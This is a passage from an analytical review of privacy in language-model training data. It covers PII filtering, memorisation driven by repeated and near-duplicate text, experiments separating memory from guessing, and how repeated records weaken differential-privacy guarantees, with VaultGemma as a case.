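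Low precision is also a problem, because a filter that flags too much deletes harmless text. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found that, on medical and legal documents, Presidio detected email addresses reliably but often missed locations, and it masked many dates that were not personal details.

Developers who filter web-scale collections mostly use patterns, which find only details with a recognisable format, because even Presidio is too slow for that much text, according to Subramani and colleagues. Small, fast models such as OpenAI's may change this, but even a filter with good recall would miss many details in collections this large. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) describes a recall of about 95 per cent as the practical benchmark for removing identifiers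 from clinical notes. At that rate, a filter would leave some 630,000 real email addresses in the Pile.

### Personal details left in training sets

Hong and colleagues searched for personal data that filtering had missed in DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion images and captions from the web. Its makers had tried to protect people by automatically blurring faces. The team downloaded a random 0.1% of the collection, used Presidio and keyword searches to find possible personal data, and checked the results by hand because many of Presidio's detections were false alarms. They found passports, driving licences, children's birth certificates, and credit cards with their security codes.

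A keyword search led to 3,634 images, of which 805 showed legible résumés or cover letters that were not obviously fake. For 168 of these, the team found a real person online who matched at least three details, such as job title and university. Scaled up to the full collection, this implies between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents, which the team treat as a lower bound. Some résumés gave a disability, a religion or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Many also listed other people as referees.

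The team estimated that the blurring tool had missed at least 100 million faces. CommonPool's makers had measured the tool's recall at about 90 per cent, but across billions of images that rate still leaves many faces unblurred.

In Larson and Leach's study, annotators looked through all 400,000 pages instead of relying on software to find sensitive data. They found sensitive items on 15,956 pages (4 per cent), including 2,342 Social Security numbers and 12,800 dates of birth. American employers of the period routinely used Social Security numbers to identify staff, so the numbers appear on ordinary personnel forms. Such a form can contain most of what a fraudster needs to impersonate someone.

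Finding personal details in a training set doesn't show that a model will repeat them. Subramani and colleagues tested this by giving Pythia models the text that came before each of 483 real items in the Pile. The largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion weights, reproduced 13.6 per cent of the items exactly, including almost 20 per cent of email addresses but only about 3 per cent of ordinary US phone numbers. An attacker would usually have less to work with, because they would rarely know the preceding text word for word.

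### Removing one person's details can expose another's

The obvious remedy is to remove whatever a model repeats from its training data and train it again. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, tried this with email addresses. They inserted addresses from the Enron emails into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 on the result. They then prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of web text and noted which addresses it produced. Finally, they deleted those addresses from the data and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 on the rest.

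Given the same prompts, the new model produced addresses that the old one had not. The team deleted these too and repeated the process until no more addresses appeared, which took four rounds. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance, the team retrained five models without removing anything, and these produced fewer new addresses than the models trained after a removal. The original model had already given the newly exposed addresses a higher probability than addresses that never came out, so they had been close to memorised from the start.

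Training on more addresses also made addresses easier to extract. The team trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from a tenth to all of them. They could extract up to 7.5 times as many of the addresses in the first tenth from the model trained on all of them as from the model trained on that tenth alone. Similar names were part of the explanation. Some addresses became extractable only after later training on other text. When the team removed the later text that shared a name with these addresses, 167 out of 177 did not become extractable.

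Both adding and removing other people's addresses can expose someone. These results are compatible if fewer addresses mean less extraction overall, while each removal still exposes a few people who were not exposed before. Subramani and colleagues cite the study as a reason to filter more, because good filtering can also protect people whose details the filter misses. That seems right for thorough filtering before training, but less reassuring when a company deletes people's details one person at a time as they complain. The experiments covered only email addresses and fine-tuning on small datasets, so the size of the effect in a full training run is unknown.

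### Private facts with no fixed form

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues that even perfect detection of names and numbers would miss a lot of private information, because people can express a private fact in any number of ways.

"What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?" gives the example of Alice, who texts her friend Bob that she is getting a divorce. Bob asks her about custody of the children and later mentions the divorce to Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages does not remove her secret, because Bob's messages still contain it. His question about custody never uses the word "divorce", so a program can detect the secret there only if it connects custody disputes with divorce. Bob could also write "did you hear she's getting a divorce?", which doesn't name Alice. Even data with a standard format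 can be hard to detect, since someone may spell out a Social Security number in words.

Brown and colleagues conclude that removal is useful for well-defined items whose sensitivity doesn't depend on context, but that nobody can claim removal alone preserves privacy. Language models have since weakened part of this objection. In Vats and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 84 per cent of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, while Presidio caught 2 per cent. But every item in that test belonged to one of the 51 types, and a question about custody doesn't obviously fit any of them. Better software also can't supply facts that are missing from the text. For example, whether Bob may tell Charlie depends on what Alice asked of him, which she may have done over the phone.

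Larson and Leach had the same problem when they drew up their list. They counted home addresses as sensitive but not business addresses, which companies had mostly published on purpose, and none of the four detectors could tell the two apart. The GPT-2 developer's details, posted as a project contact, are hard to classify for the same reason. Pattern matching would flag them, but an annotator might reasonably treat them as business contact details.

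### Solove's case against sensitive categories

Brown and colleagues doubt that software can find everything on a list of sensitive types of data. Solove, a law professor, thinks having such a list is a mistake. He argues that the legal categories are arbitrary, that no coherent theory explains what belongs in them, and that many of their boundaries are too blurry to be useful.

There is some evidence that sensitivity tiers are blurry. Two annotators who checked the labels in Vats and colleagues' benchmark agreed almost perfectly on most points, but on the sensitivity tier they agreed 90.5 per cent of the time, when chance alone would have produced about 87 per cent. The categories also match harm only loosely. Hong and colleagues' search for names linked to a religion turned up religious leaders, such as rabbis, among the results. A rabbi's religion belongs to a special category, yet a model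 that mentions it is unlikely to hurt anyone. An address belongs to no special category, but it may be the most dangerous fact to reveal about a woman hiding from a violent former husband.

Solove's strongest point is that companies can often infer sensitive facts from ordinary ones, as the American retailer Target did when it identified a pregnant teenager from her shopping. Many privacy laws therefore also protect data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. But modern machine learning makes such inferences possible from nearly all personal data, so the sensitive categories can "swallow up everything". Solove would base legal protection on harm and risk instead of the nature of the data.

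Ohm and Solove both start from harm, but Ohm wants to improve the list of sensitive categories, while Solove would abandon it. Ohm's approach seems more practical for identifiers, because a valid card number with its security code is dangerous almost anywhere, and a filter must screen billions of items without knowing who will use them. Solove is more convincing about facts such as religion or health, where the harm depends largely on whom the fact concerns and who learns it.

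### Is the membership-based definition more expansive?

Lee and colleagues wrote that their definition is more expansive than one based on sensitivity. Three cases test this.

| What the model does | Membership-based definition | Sensitivity-based definition |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a medical note about a named patient, found on a single page of its training data | Breach | Breach |
| Repeats a harmless but distinctive forum post | Breach | No breach |
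| Correctly infers the illness of someone who is absent from the data | No breach | Breach, if inferred facts count |

The definitions agree about the medical note, but they lead to different remedies. A filter like OpenAI's would mask the patient's name but leave the diagnosis, since it has no category for health. Masking the name is usually enough, but not if the note describes the only 97-year-old former mayor in a small town. Differential privacy, with the whole page treated as one record, would limit how much the model could reveal of any part of the note, without anyone having to decide which words were sensitive.

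Suppose the forum post is a long comic poem about a broken dishwasher. A model trained on a similar collection without the poem would practically never produce it, so repeating it is a leak under the membership-based definition. But no ordinary list of sensitive data would include it. A list that included all personal data in the European sense could cover the poem, because a web search for its distinctive wording could lead to the author's username, and from there to more private posts. But such a list would cover almost anything an identifiable person writes, so it would have little to do with sensitivity.

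In the last case, a user pastes a colleague's emails into a chatbot and asks what is wrong with him. The model learned from medical literature that certain changes in writing can accompany a particular illness, and it names the illness correctly. It would have learned the same pattern from any similar training set, so under the membership-based definition nothing has leaked. Shokri and colleagues adopted that definition to exclude such inferences. Yet the user has learned of an illness the colleague didn't tell them about, and a sensitivity-based definition should prevent that. Filtering the training data wouldn't have helped the colleague, because the data contained nothing about him.

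The specialists who defended the US census would reply that calling it a breach to infer illness from someone's writing turns science into an attack on privacy. This argument is persuasive for the general link between writing and illness, which medicine needs, but less so for a chatbot that diagnoses a stranger, because a developer could train the model on the link and still train it to decline such requests.

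Lee and colleagues' claim holds for the material they studied, which was passages copied from the training data. The membership-based definition covers such passages whatever they contain, except perhaps a secret copied onto very many pages, since a similar training set would probably contain it too. The claim doesn't hold for everything a model can reveal. The forum post counts only under the membership-based definition and the inferred illness only under the sensitivity-based one, so neither definition covers every case the other does. A chatbot can also find a diagnosis through a live web search and repeat it, which discloses sensitive data without revealing anything about the training set.

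## Why repeated text is memorised more

A model can leak a phone number from its weights only if it memorised the number during training, and that depends heavily on how many copies the training data contains. Near-copies count as well as exact ones, the order of training matters, and some of the personal details that models appeared to remember were probably good guesses.

### What another copy adds

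Each time a model trains on a passage, the correct next token becomes slightly more probable at each position. A passage that appears ten times in the data gets this boost ten times in one pass. Training on other documents between copies changes the same weights and can partly undo the effect. Other documents also make ordinary prose more predictable by teaching the model which words usually follow which. They barely help it predict a phone number, because only copies of the number make its particular digits more probable.

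These small gains multiply over the length of a passage. Suppose a model gives each token of a 25-token passage a probability of 60 per cent after training on one copy and 79 per cent after ten. The probability of the whole passage rises almost a thousandfold, from about 3 in a million to about 3 in a thousand. These figures are invented, but measurements on real models show a rise of about that size.

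### How developers find repeated text

Comparing every document in a web collection with every other would take far too long, so Lee and colleagues used two shortcuts.

One of them finds exact matches. It joins all the documents into one string and sorts every position in it alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the string "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Repeated text appears at the start of neighbouring entries, as "ana" does in the second and third, so a single pass through the list finds every repeat. Lee and colleagues looked for matches of at least 50 tokens and deleted the extra copies.

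The other finds whole documents that are nearly the same, such as flight adverts that differ only in their cities and dates. The program cuts each document into overlapping runs of five tokens. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together. To save time, a method called MinHash estimates s from a fingerprint of each document. With the paper's settings, it flags a pair as a possible match with probability

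1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

This is 99.5 per cent when s is 0.8, 30 per cent when it is 0.7 and 0.04 per cent when it is 0.5. The program then compares each flagged pair in full and counts them as duplicates if changing less than a fifth of the tokens would turn one into the other.

Lee and colleagues tried both methods on C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. Its makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, but exact matching still found that 7.18 per cent of the tokens belonged to repeated stretches. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times. In a collection of news articles, the share was 19.4 per cent, partly because many sites publish the same story.

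Neither method is designed to catch contact details. A 30-token forum signature with a name, a town and a phone number might appear under 500 different posts. Exact matching misses it because it is shorter than 50 tokens, and document matching misses it because the posts differ. A developer can therefore deduplicate a collection thoroughly by these standards and still train on hundreds of copies of someone's phone number.

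### What deduplication changed

Lee and colleagues trained three models, each with 1.5 billion weights, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. Each model then wrote 100,000 texts without a prompt. The team counted a token as memorised if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data. After one pass through the data, the share of memorised tokens was 1.926 per cent for the original model, 0.189 per cent after document matching and 0.138 per cent after exact matching. After two passes, the shares were 1.571, 0.264 and 0.168 per cent, a somewhat smaller gap.

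The deduplicated models still memorised some text. When prompted with the openings of passages that had been duplicates in the original C4, they still copied the rest more often than they did for unique passages.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) compared how often strings of 100 characters occurred in the training data with how often models generated them. The models had between 117 million and 1.5 billion weights. On average, they generated a string that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. If they had simply reproduced the frequencies in their training data, they would have generated it only ten times as often. Kandpal and colleagues do not explain the steep rise, but a plausible reason is that small gains in the probability of each token multiply over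 many tokens.

Extra passes through the data had a similar but milder effect. Doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the model's output of training strings, whether the data contained few copies of them or many.

Kandpal and colleagues also used two of Lee and colleagues' models to generate a million texts each. The model trained on the original C4 produced 1,427,212 different strings of 400 characters that occurred in its training data. The model trained on the version without exact repeats produced 68,090, about 21 times fewer.

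These are good results for a precaution that takes little effort and did not make the models worse at predicting text. But they cover all memorised text, much of it harmless, and the most heavily repeated passages contribute most to the totals. A twentyfold fall in copied text does not mean that the risk falls twentyfold for a person whose address is on three web pages. If each page presents the address differently, deduplication may leave all three copies.

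### Text that occurs only once

Some of the text extracted in the GPT-2 study came from a single document, which seems to contradict the idea that repeated text is memorised more. One explanation is that a single document can contain many copies of the same line, and GPT-2's developers had not removed these copies.

Kandpal and colleagues' figures also show that text with a single copy in the training data can sometimes be detected. They tested how well three membership scores could pick out text that a model had copied from its training data. For strings with a single copy, all three scores were close to chance overall, while for heavily repeated strings the AUC reached 0.90. But at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the best score identified 10 per cent of the single-copy strings, 100 times as many as guessing would, and up to 60 per cent of the heavily repeated ones. The single-copy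 strings had all appeared in the model's output, so they were not typical of text that occurs once.

In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) looked for such passages in two open models, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, using copies the developers saved throughout training. They gave each model 32 tokens of a passage and counted the edits needed to turn its next 64 tokens into the real ones, so that near-verbatim recall also counted. They concentrated on passages that the models had been trained on only once and that a compression program could not shrink by much, since simple, repetitive text is easy to learn and rarely private.

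Most of the passages the models memorised were repeated ones, and the models never memorised the vast majority of complex passages that appeared only once. But a few of these stayed memorised long after their single appearance in training. Others seemed to disappear, then returned thousands of training steps later without appearing in training again. Small random changes to the weights could also bring back passages that a model no longer produced. A test on the finished model may therefore miss text that further training would cause it to produce.

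Some of these passages may have been less rare than they seemed. The paper's examples include a disclaimer from a personal blog and an automatic message from a help channel for the Ubuntu operating system. Both are stock text, and slightly different versions probably appear on many other pages. Duan and colleagues counted a passage as repeated only if another document shared a run of at least 30 tokens with it, so they could have missed lightly reworded versions.

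### Near-copies

Experiments at Imperial College London show that altered copies of a passage contribute to its memorisation. For *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and tossed a coin for each to decide whether to include it in further training of an existing model. They added several altered versions of each included passage. They then measured how well a membership score could tell the included passages from the others, and worked out how many exact copies would have given the same result.

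When a tenth of a text's tokens were replaced at random, the altered version contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, depending on the model, so two such versions had more effect than one exact copy. Even with half the tokens replaced, a version counted for 0.13 to 0.19 of an exact copy. The results were similar for all four models, which came from EleutherAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta and had between one and three billion weights. Inserting random tokens weakened the effect even less. A version with one random token after every 20 original ones still counted for 0.83 of an exact copy.

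Web collections contain many near-copies. In SlimPajama, whose makers had removed duplicate documents, Shilov and colleagues found that a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 versions with about a tenth of the tokens changed. If each of these adds 0.6 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, as in the experiments, the total effect is that of about 2,800 exact copies, and counting only exact copies misses nearly two-thirds of it.

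The team's earlier paper, *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), explains why the usual filter misses these versions. Exact matching needs 50 identical tokens in a row, so four changes spread evenly through a 100-token passage defeat it. Yet in that experiment, four changes in each version lowered the membership score's AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87. In the Pile, almost 30 per cent of repeated sequences had at least one version that differed by four tokens or fewer. Earlier studies that related memorisation to the number of exact copies had therefore undercounted the copies. A stricter filter would catch more of them, but the researchers warn that it could also remove useful text (reported in Ntumba, 2026, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*).

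Near-copies also make it harder to tell whether a text was in the training data. Developers often check by searching for shared runs of characters or tokens. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* warns that the choice of matching rule matters, because a model may complete a text word for word even when the search finds no copy of it.

The effect of a copy in entirely different words is less clear. Shilov and colleagues found that replacements that kept a passage's meaning led to only marginally more memorisation than random ones, so shared tokens seem to matter more than shared meaning. Their models were small, however. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. How much such copies matter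 also depends on whether someone wants to recover the original wording or only a fact, such as a person's date of birth.

### Invented people, inserted a known number of times

Widely copied text often differs in other ways from text that occurs once. It may be simpler or more famous, and either could make it easier to memorise. To isolate the effect of repetition, a researcher needs to choose at random which texts appear in the training data and how many times.

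In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this on a larger scale than earlier experiments. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights from scratch, on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted invented biographies into the training data for some of the models, with details such as a birthplace, a university, a date of birth, an email address and a random identification code. They randomly chose whether each biography appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. All the inserted material, which also included book passages and test questions, made up less than 0.1 per cent of the training tokens.

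The table gives the AUC of the simplest membership score for the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens. This score uses only the probability that the model assigns to a text.

| Copies inserted | Biographies | Passages from little-known books |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 0.897 | 0.732 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The score is little better than guessing for text with one copy and nearly perfect for text with 64. This fits the weak results of membership inference on models trained on web-scale data, in which most documents occur once or a few times.

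Recovering a detail is a harder test than recognising a text. With 16 copies, the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller collection supplied a missing detail almost 100 per cent of the time when the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography. It did much worse when given only the person's name, which is closer to everyday use. The model also memorised some kinds of detail better than others, so it could repeat one fact from a biography and fail on another.

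Whether repetition appears to have an effect also depends on how strict the test is. After training on four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the same model gave it a measurably higher probability than comparable passages it had not been trained on, but was no more likely to reproduce it word for word. Exact reproduction became more common only at 16 copies. A developer who tests only for exact reproduction would therefore miss the effect of four copies.

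Wei and colleagues also show that the effect of repetition depends on the size of the training collection. With the same number of copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion, probably because more unrelated training came between copies. But larger models memorised text after fewer copies. Commercial developers use both more data and larger models than the study did, so the finding about 16 copies doesn't apply directly to commercial chatbots.

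Timing also mattered. When the team inserted the copies only during the first quarter of training, tests on the finished 1-billion-weight model found no memorisation. When they inserted them only during the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the copies were spread throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore suggest putting sensitive data early in training. That would help with data a developer has already identified as sensitive, but Duan and colleagues found that text a model seems to have forgotten can return. Wei and colleagues also describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorised.

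In a further experiment, they replaced the exact copies of each biography with reworded versions, and the models still learned the personal details. With many versions of each biography, the 8-billion-weight model trained on reworded text was better at supplying a detail from the name alone than the model trained on exact copies. Rewording may protect a passage to some extent, but it doesn't protect the facts in it. A person's phone number may be easier to get from a model if it appears in twenty directories with different layouts than if it appears twenty times in the same layout.

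### A fine-tuning study where frequency explained little

One recent result appears to contradict the link between repetition and memorisation. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model, on 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. They compared how often each patient's or doctor's name occurred in the records with how often the model produced it. Frequency in the records explained less than 24 per cent of the variation, and they conclude that it is a poor predictor of memorisation.

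The training set-up explains at least part of this. The model was learning to write follow-up plans, and the names appeared only in the input records. Unlike repetition in web text, repeating a name in the input does not add training steps towards producing that name. Names in page headers were among the most frequent in the records, but the model memorised them only when the team made each training step about ten times larger.

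The counting method also made it hard to separate memorisation from guessing. The prompts included the first letter of the missing name, and any name that occurred somewhere in the records counted as a match, even if it was wrong for that place. The fine-tuned model produced 11,754 matches, while the original Llama model, which had never trained on these private records, produced 9,638. Most of the matches may therefore have been common German names that any model would produce. Szep and colleagues make a good case that frequency is not enough to predict which names come out in this kind of fine-tuning, but their results are weak evidence against the relation that Kandpal and colleagues and Wei and colleagues found when models train directly on repeated text.

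### Memory or a good guess

The same doubt applies to many earlier reports of models leaking contact details. If a prompt contains a person's name and employer, a model may produce the right email address by following the usual pattern. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (January 2026), Luo, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the apparent recall depends on such hints.

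For each email address or phone number, they found the longest run of characters it shared with the prompt and divided that run's length by the length of the whole item. For email addresses, they did this separately for the parts before and after the @ sign, ignoring endings such as ".com", and took a weighted average. For example, if Maria Rossi's Gmail address is her name written as one word, it scores 0.93 out of 1 after a prompt that contains her name and the word "email", because the prompt supplies 14 of the 15 letters, all but the "g" of "gmail".

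The researchers tested three models with between 560 million and 13 billion weights on pages in 32 languages from mC4, the multilingual version of C4. Given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model reproduced 527 email addresses (1.08 per cent) and 118 phone numbers (0.23 per cent). The email addresses it got right had an average hint score of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. In many successful cases, the prompt contained a fax number or another extension that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers counted only items with a score below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero.

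Their most convincing evidence comes from another 16,826 examples whose contact details were not in the training data. At each level of hints, the models did about as well on these as on details they had trained on. A model can't have memorised an address it wasn't trained on, so memorisation isn't needed to explain most of the successes with strong hints.

Prompts that gave only a name, or a name and one other detail, produced even fewer correct answers. About 80 per cent of the correct email addresses were Gmail addresses, mostly based on the person's name. The few correct phone numbers were all Russian, and each prompt included an email address containing the number's digits. Eight membership scores also did little better than chance on passages with personal details, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60.

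A few cases remain after these controls. The detailed results for the largest model include an email address in the Belarusian data that shared nothing with the prompt, and phone numbers in the English and Swedish data with hint scores of 0.20 and 0.33 respectively. It is hard to see how the model could have guessed these. They may have been widely repeated public numbers or addresses, but Luo and colleagues do not break down their results by the number of copies, so there is no way to tell.

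The largest model also produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers when the researchers asked only for a list of email addresses or phone numbers. The real phone numbers made up 0.28 per cent of those it wrote, which implies a total of about 740,000, so some of the matches could be coincidence. Many of the email addresses were generic, such as those beginning with "info". None of the real details matched those from the other tests, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that the model holds no stable memory of them. That conclusion seems too strong, because an open request is likely to bring out the most repeated details in the whole collection, while the other tests used details from particular pages.

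The paper's conclusion that personal details leak only negligibly also does not hold for all other models. In the GPT-J experiment, the model had no name to work from, yet it produced hundreds of real addresses from the Enron emails. Some of these could be guesses, because many Enron addresses combine a first name and a surname in the same way. But guessing cannot explain the results of Wei and colleagues' experiment with biographies. They randomly chose how many copies of each biography to include in the training data, and used biographies with no copies to measure how well a model could do by guessing. The biographies also contained random identification codes, which nobody can work out from a name.

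The two studies are consistent if most contact details on the web occur too rarely for a model to memorise them, while those with many copies are at real risk. Luo and colleagues have shown that a correct email address is poor evidence of memorisation when the prompt contains the person's name, because the model may have guessed the address from the name. The software developer's fax number is stronger evidence, because GPT-2 produced it from little more than a repeated place name, which gave the model nothing from which to guess the number.

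## Whether repetition makes information less private

A model is most likely to memorise details that appear many times in its training data, and these also seem the least secret. If a phone number is already on fifty websites, a model that repeats it hardly seems to reveal anything. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) mention this assumption in passing in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, describing frequently repeated information as "less likely to be privacy-sensitive". If it were generally true, the link between repetition and memorisation would be much less worrying.

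### Counting the documents that contain a text

Carlini and colleagues built a similar assumption into their measure of memorisation in the GPT-2 study. They call a string k-eidetic memorised if someone can extract it from the model and it appears in at most k training examples. ("Eidetic" memory is the ability to recall something after a single exposure.) For a string s and a training set X, the second condition is

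|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

For GPT-2, each web page was one training example, so k is the number of pages that contain a string. A random string that occurred 311 times on a single page still has k = 1.

Carlini and colleagues treat memorisation as worse when k is small, meaning that the text appears in few training documents. GPT-2 could recite the whole MIT licence, a standard software licence that occurs thousands of times online, and every model has to memorise how to spell common words, but neither is a privacy problem. A name and phone number that appear in only a few documents are more worrying, because hardly any other source would have supplied them. The team set no value of k at which memorisation becomes harmful, and say only that harm is more likely at smaller values. Al Sahili and colleagues still used this definition in 2025 and interpreted low values of k the same way.

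*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* also gives an exception. A company may mention the name of an unreleased product many times in private, so the name has a large k but is still sensitive. The paper sets such cases aside because extraction is more impressive when k is small. That was reasonable in a study meant to show that models memorise rare text at all, but k is a weaker guide to harm in general, because it only counts training documents and doesn't reflect who was meant to read them.

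### Secrets that hundreds of people share

Brown and colleagues argue that widely shared secrets are common. Employees may repeatedly send each other a company's credit card number, but it remains private from outsiders. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of files about offshore companies, for over a year before they published anything. A model trained on their emails could have revealed the names of suspects or sources. Deduplication might not have prevented this, since the journalists would have discussed the same secret in different words. They later published their findings, but still had to keep their sources' names secret.

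Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no fixed number of people who must know a fact before it stops being sensitive. Some people tell their closest secrets only to a few friends, while others discuss the same subjects in a large support group. Any fixed threshold would leave some private facts unprotected and protect others that aren't private. A threshold of 1,000 people would protect the journalists but not a secret known to 5,000 employees, and would also protect a restaurant's phone number that only 200 people have looked up.

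These examples come from emails and private chats, whereas most training text comes from web pages that anyone can open. On the open web, many copies are better evidence that something is no longer secret. But copies can also multiply because people are violating someone's privacy. Brown and colleagues mention doxing, which is publishing someone's personal details to harm them. If an address spreads from one forum to fifty, k rises with every new violation. The number of copies therefore indicates how easily a stranger could find the address, but not whether the resident has any less reason to object.

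### How copies weaken a formal guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any training result, to a factor of e^ε. If a phone number appears in k records, the limit for all of them together follows from applying the definition k times. Let D₀ be a training set without any of these records, and let D₁, D₂ and so on up to Dₖ be the sets that result from adding them one at a time. Each set differs from the one before it by a single record, so

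Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(Dₖ₋₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[M(Dₖ₋₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S]

A procedure that protects one record at ε therefore protects a group of k records only at kε. Because kε is in the exponent, the protection weakens quickly as k grows. The table gives the highest share of members that an attacker could identify, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, when testing whether the whole group was in the training data.

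| Records containing the number | Limit at ε = 0.5 | Limit at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.74% |
| 2 | 0.27% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.45% | 40% |
| 10 | 15% | No useful limit |
| 20 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

At ε = 0.5, the formula gives more than 2,000 per cent for twenty records, which rules out nothing.

This weakening reflects a real increase in risk, not just a loose step in the proof. Suppose the clinic adds noise to a count of visits instead of patients, and one woman made ten visits. The true count is 100 without her and 110 with her, and the noise is unchanged. An attacker who accuses her only when the published figure is above 105.6 still has a 1 per cent chance of a false accusation. But if she is in the data, the attacker now catches her about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when she added only one to the count.

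The relaxed form of differential privacy, which adds a small constant δ to the limit, has a further problem. Every step in the chain adds another δ and multiplies the earlier ones by e^ε, so the total for k records is

δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

*Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training* (2020) does not account for this growth. It proposes to protect a person who contributes several sentences to the training data by dividing ε by the number of sentences and leaving δ unchanged. That works for the pure form of the guarantee, but in the relaxed form δ has to shrink as well. Even in the pure form, protecting someone's 100 sentences at ε = 1 means protecting each sentence at ε = 0.01, which takes far more noise.

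Kandpal and colleagues conclude that developers still need to deduplicate their data when they train with differential privacy, because exact or near-exact copies can have a large combined effect even though each copy's effect is small.

### What counts as one record

The group rule counts records, so a guarantee also depends on its privacy unit, meaning what the developer treats as one record. Suppose someone has posted 200 messages on a forum, each with a phone number in the signature. If each message is a record, the number appears in 200 records, and a guarantee of ε = 0.5 per record gives it no meaningful protection. If all of one person's text is a record, the number appears in only one, and the full guarantee applies. Two developers can therefore both report ε = 0.5 but give this person very different protection.

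Brown and colleagues consider the larger unit much more appropriate and say it matches the original intention behind differential privacy. But it requires knowing who wrote each document, and Carlini and colleagues point out that text scraped from the web isn't labelled by author. Treating each page as a record needs no labels, but details such as the software developer's contact information might appear on more than one page. The GPT-2 team therefore found it unclear how to apply differential privacy to web data in a principled way.

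Even perfect labels would not cover what other people write about someone. In the Enron emails, Brown and colleagues found that an employee had sent his wife's Social Security number to a colleague. Removing everything the wife wrote would not remove the number, because it was in her husband's email. Alice's divorce poses the same problem, because Bob wrote about it too. Treating each whole conversation as one record would cover Bob's replies to Alice, but not his later message to Charlie.

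Ideally, the unit of protection would be the secret itself, so that the model would come out much the same whether the training data contained every mention of Alice's divorce or none. But the developer would then have to recognise every mention, which differential privacy is meant to make unnecessary. *On Privacy and Confidentiality of Communications in Organizational Graphs* (2021) proposes a compromise for messages within a company, which models how the messages of connected colleagues are related and adjusts the protection to match. This protects shared information better than treating each record separately and loses less accuracy than protecting whole groups. However, the method covers only counts of short word sequences, and the paper leaves open whether it could work for training a language model.

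### VaultGemma and its repeated sequences

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-weight model and the largest open language model yet trained with differential privacy from the start. Ordinary training calculates how each example in a batch would change the weights and applies the average change. VaultGemma's training first shrank any example's change above a set size, then added random noise to the total. This limits the effect of a single example, but fifty copies can still push the weights in the same direction fifty times while the amount of noise stays the same.

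The *VaultGemma* technical report (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. These sequences do not correspond to documents or people. Google split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. For text in seven sequences, the group rule allows a probability to change by a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. From thirteen sequences onwards, the δ term alone exceeds 1, so the rule no longer guarantees anything. A more detailed analysis of the training procedure might give a somewhat tighter limit.

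Google researchers Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, a blog post about the model's release, that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but they expect it to be able to provide relevant information that many sequences contain. They add that protecting all of a user's data would be better where developers can match data to users.

To test for memorisation, Google took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and compared its output with the next 50. It found no exact matches or near-matches (outputs that differed by no more than 10 per cent). The test did detect memorisation in every earlier Gemma model in the comparison, so it can find memorised text. But Diwan, Wang and Alabi object in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that a random sample probably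 consists mostly of passages that occur once, which models rarely memorise anyway.

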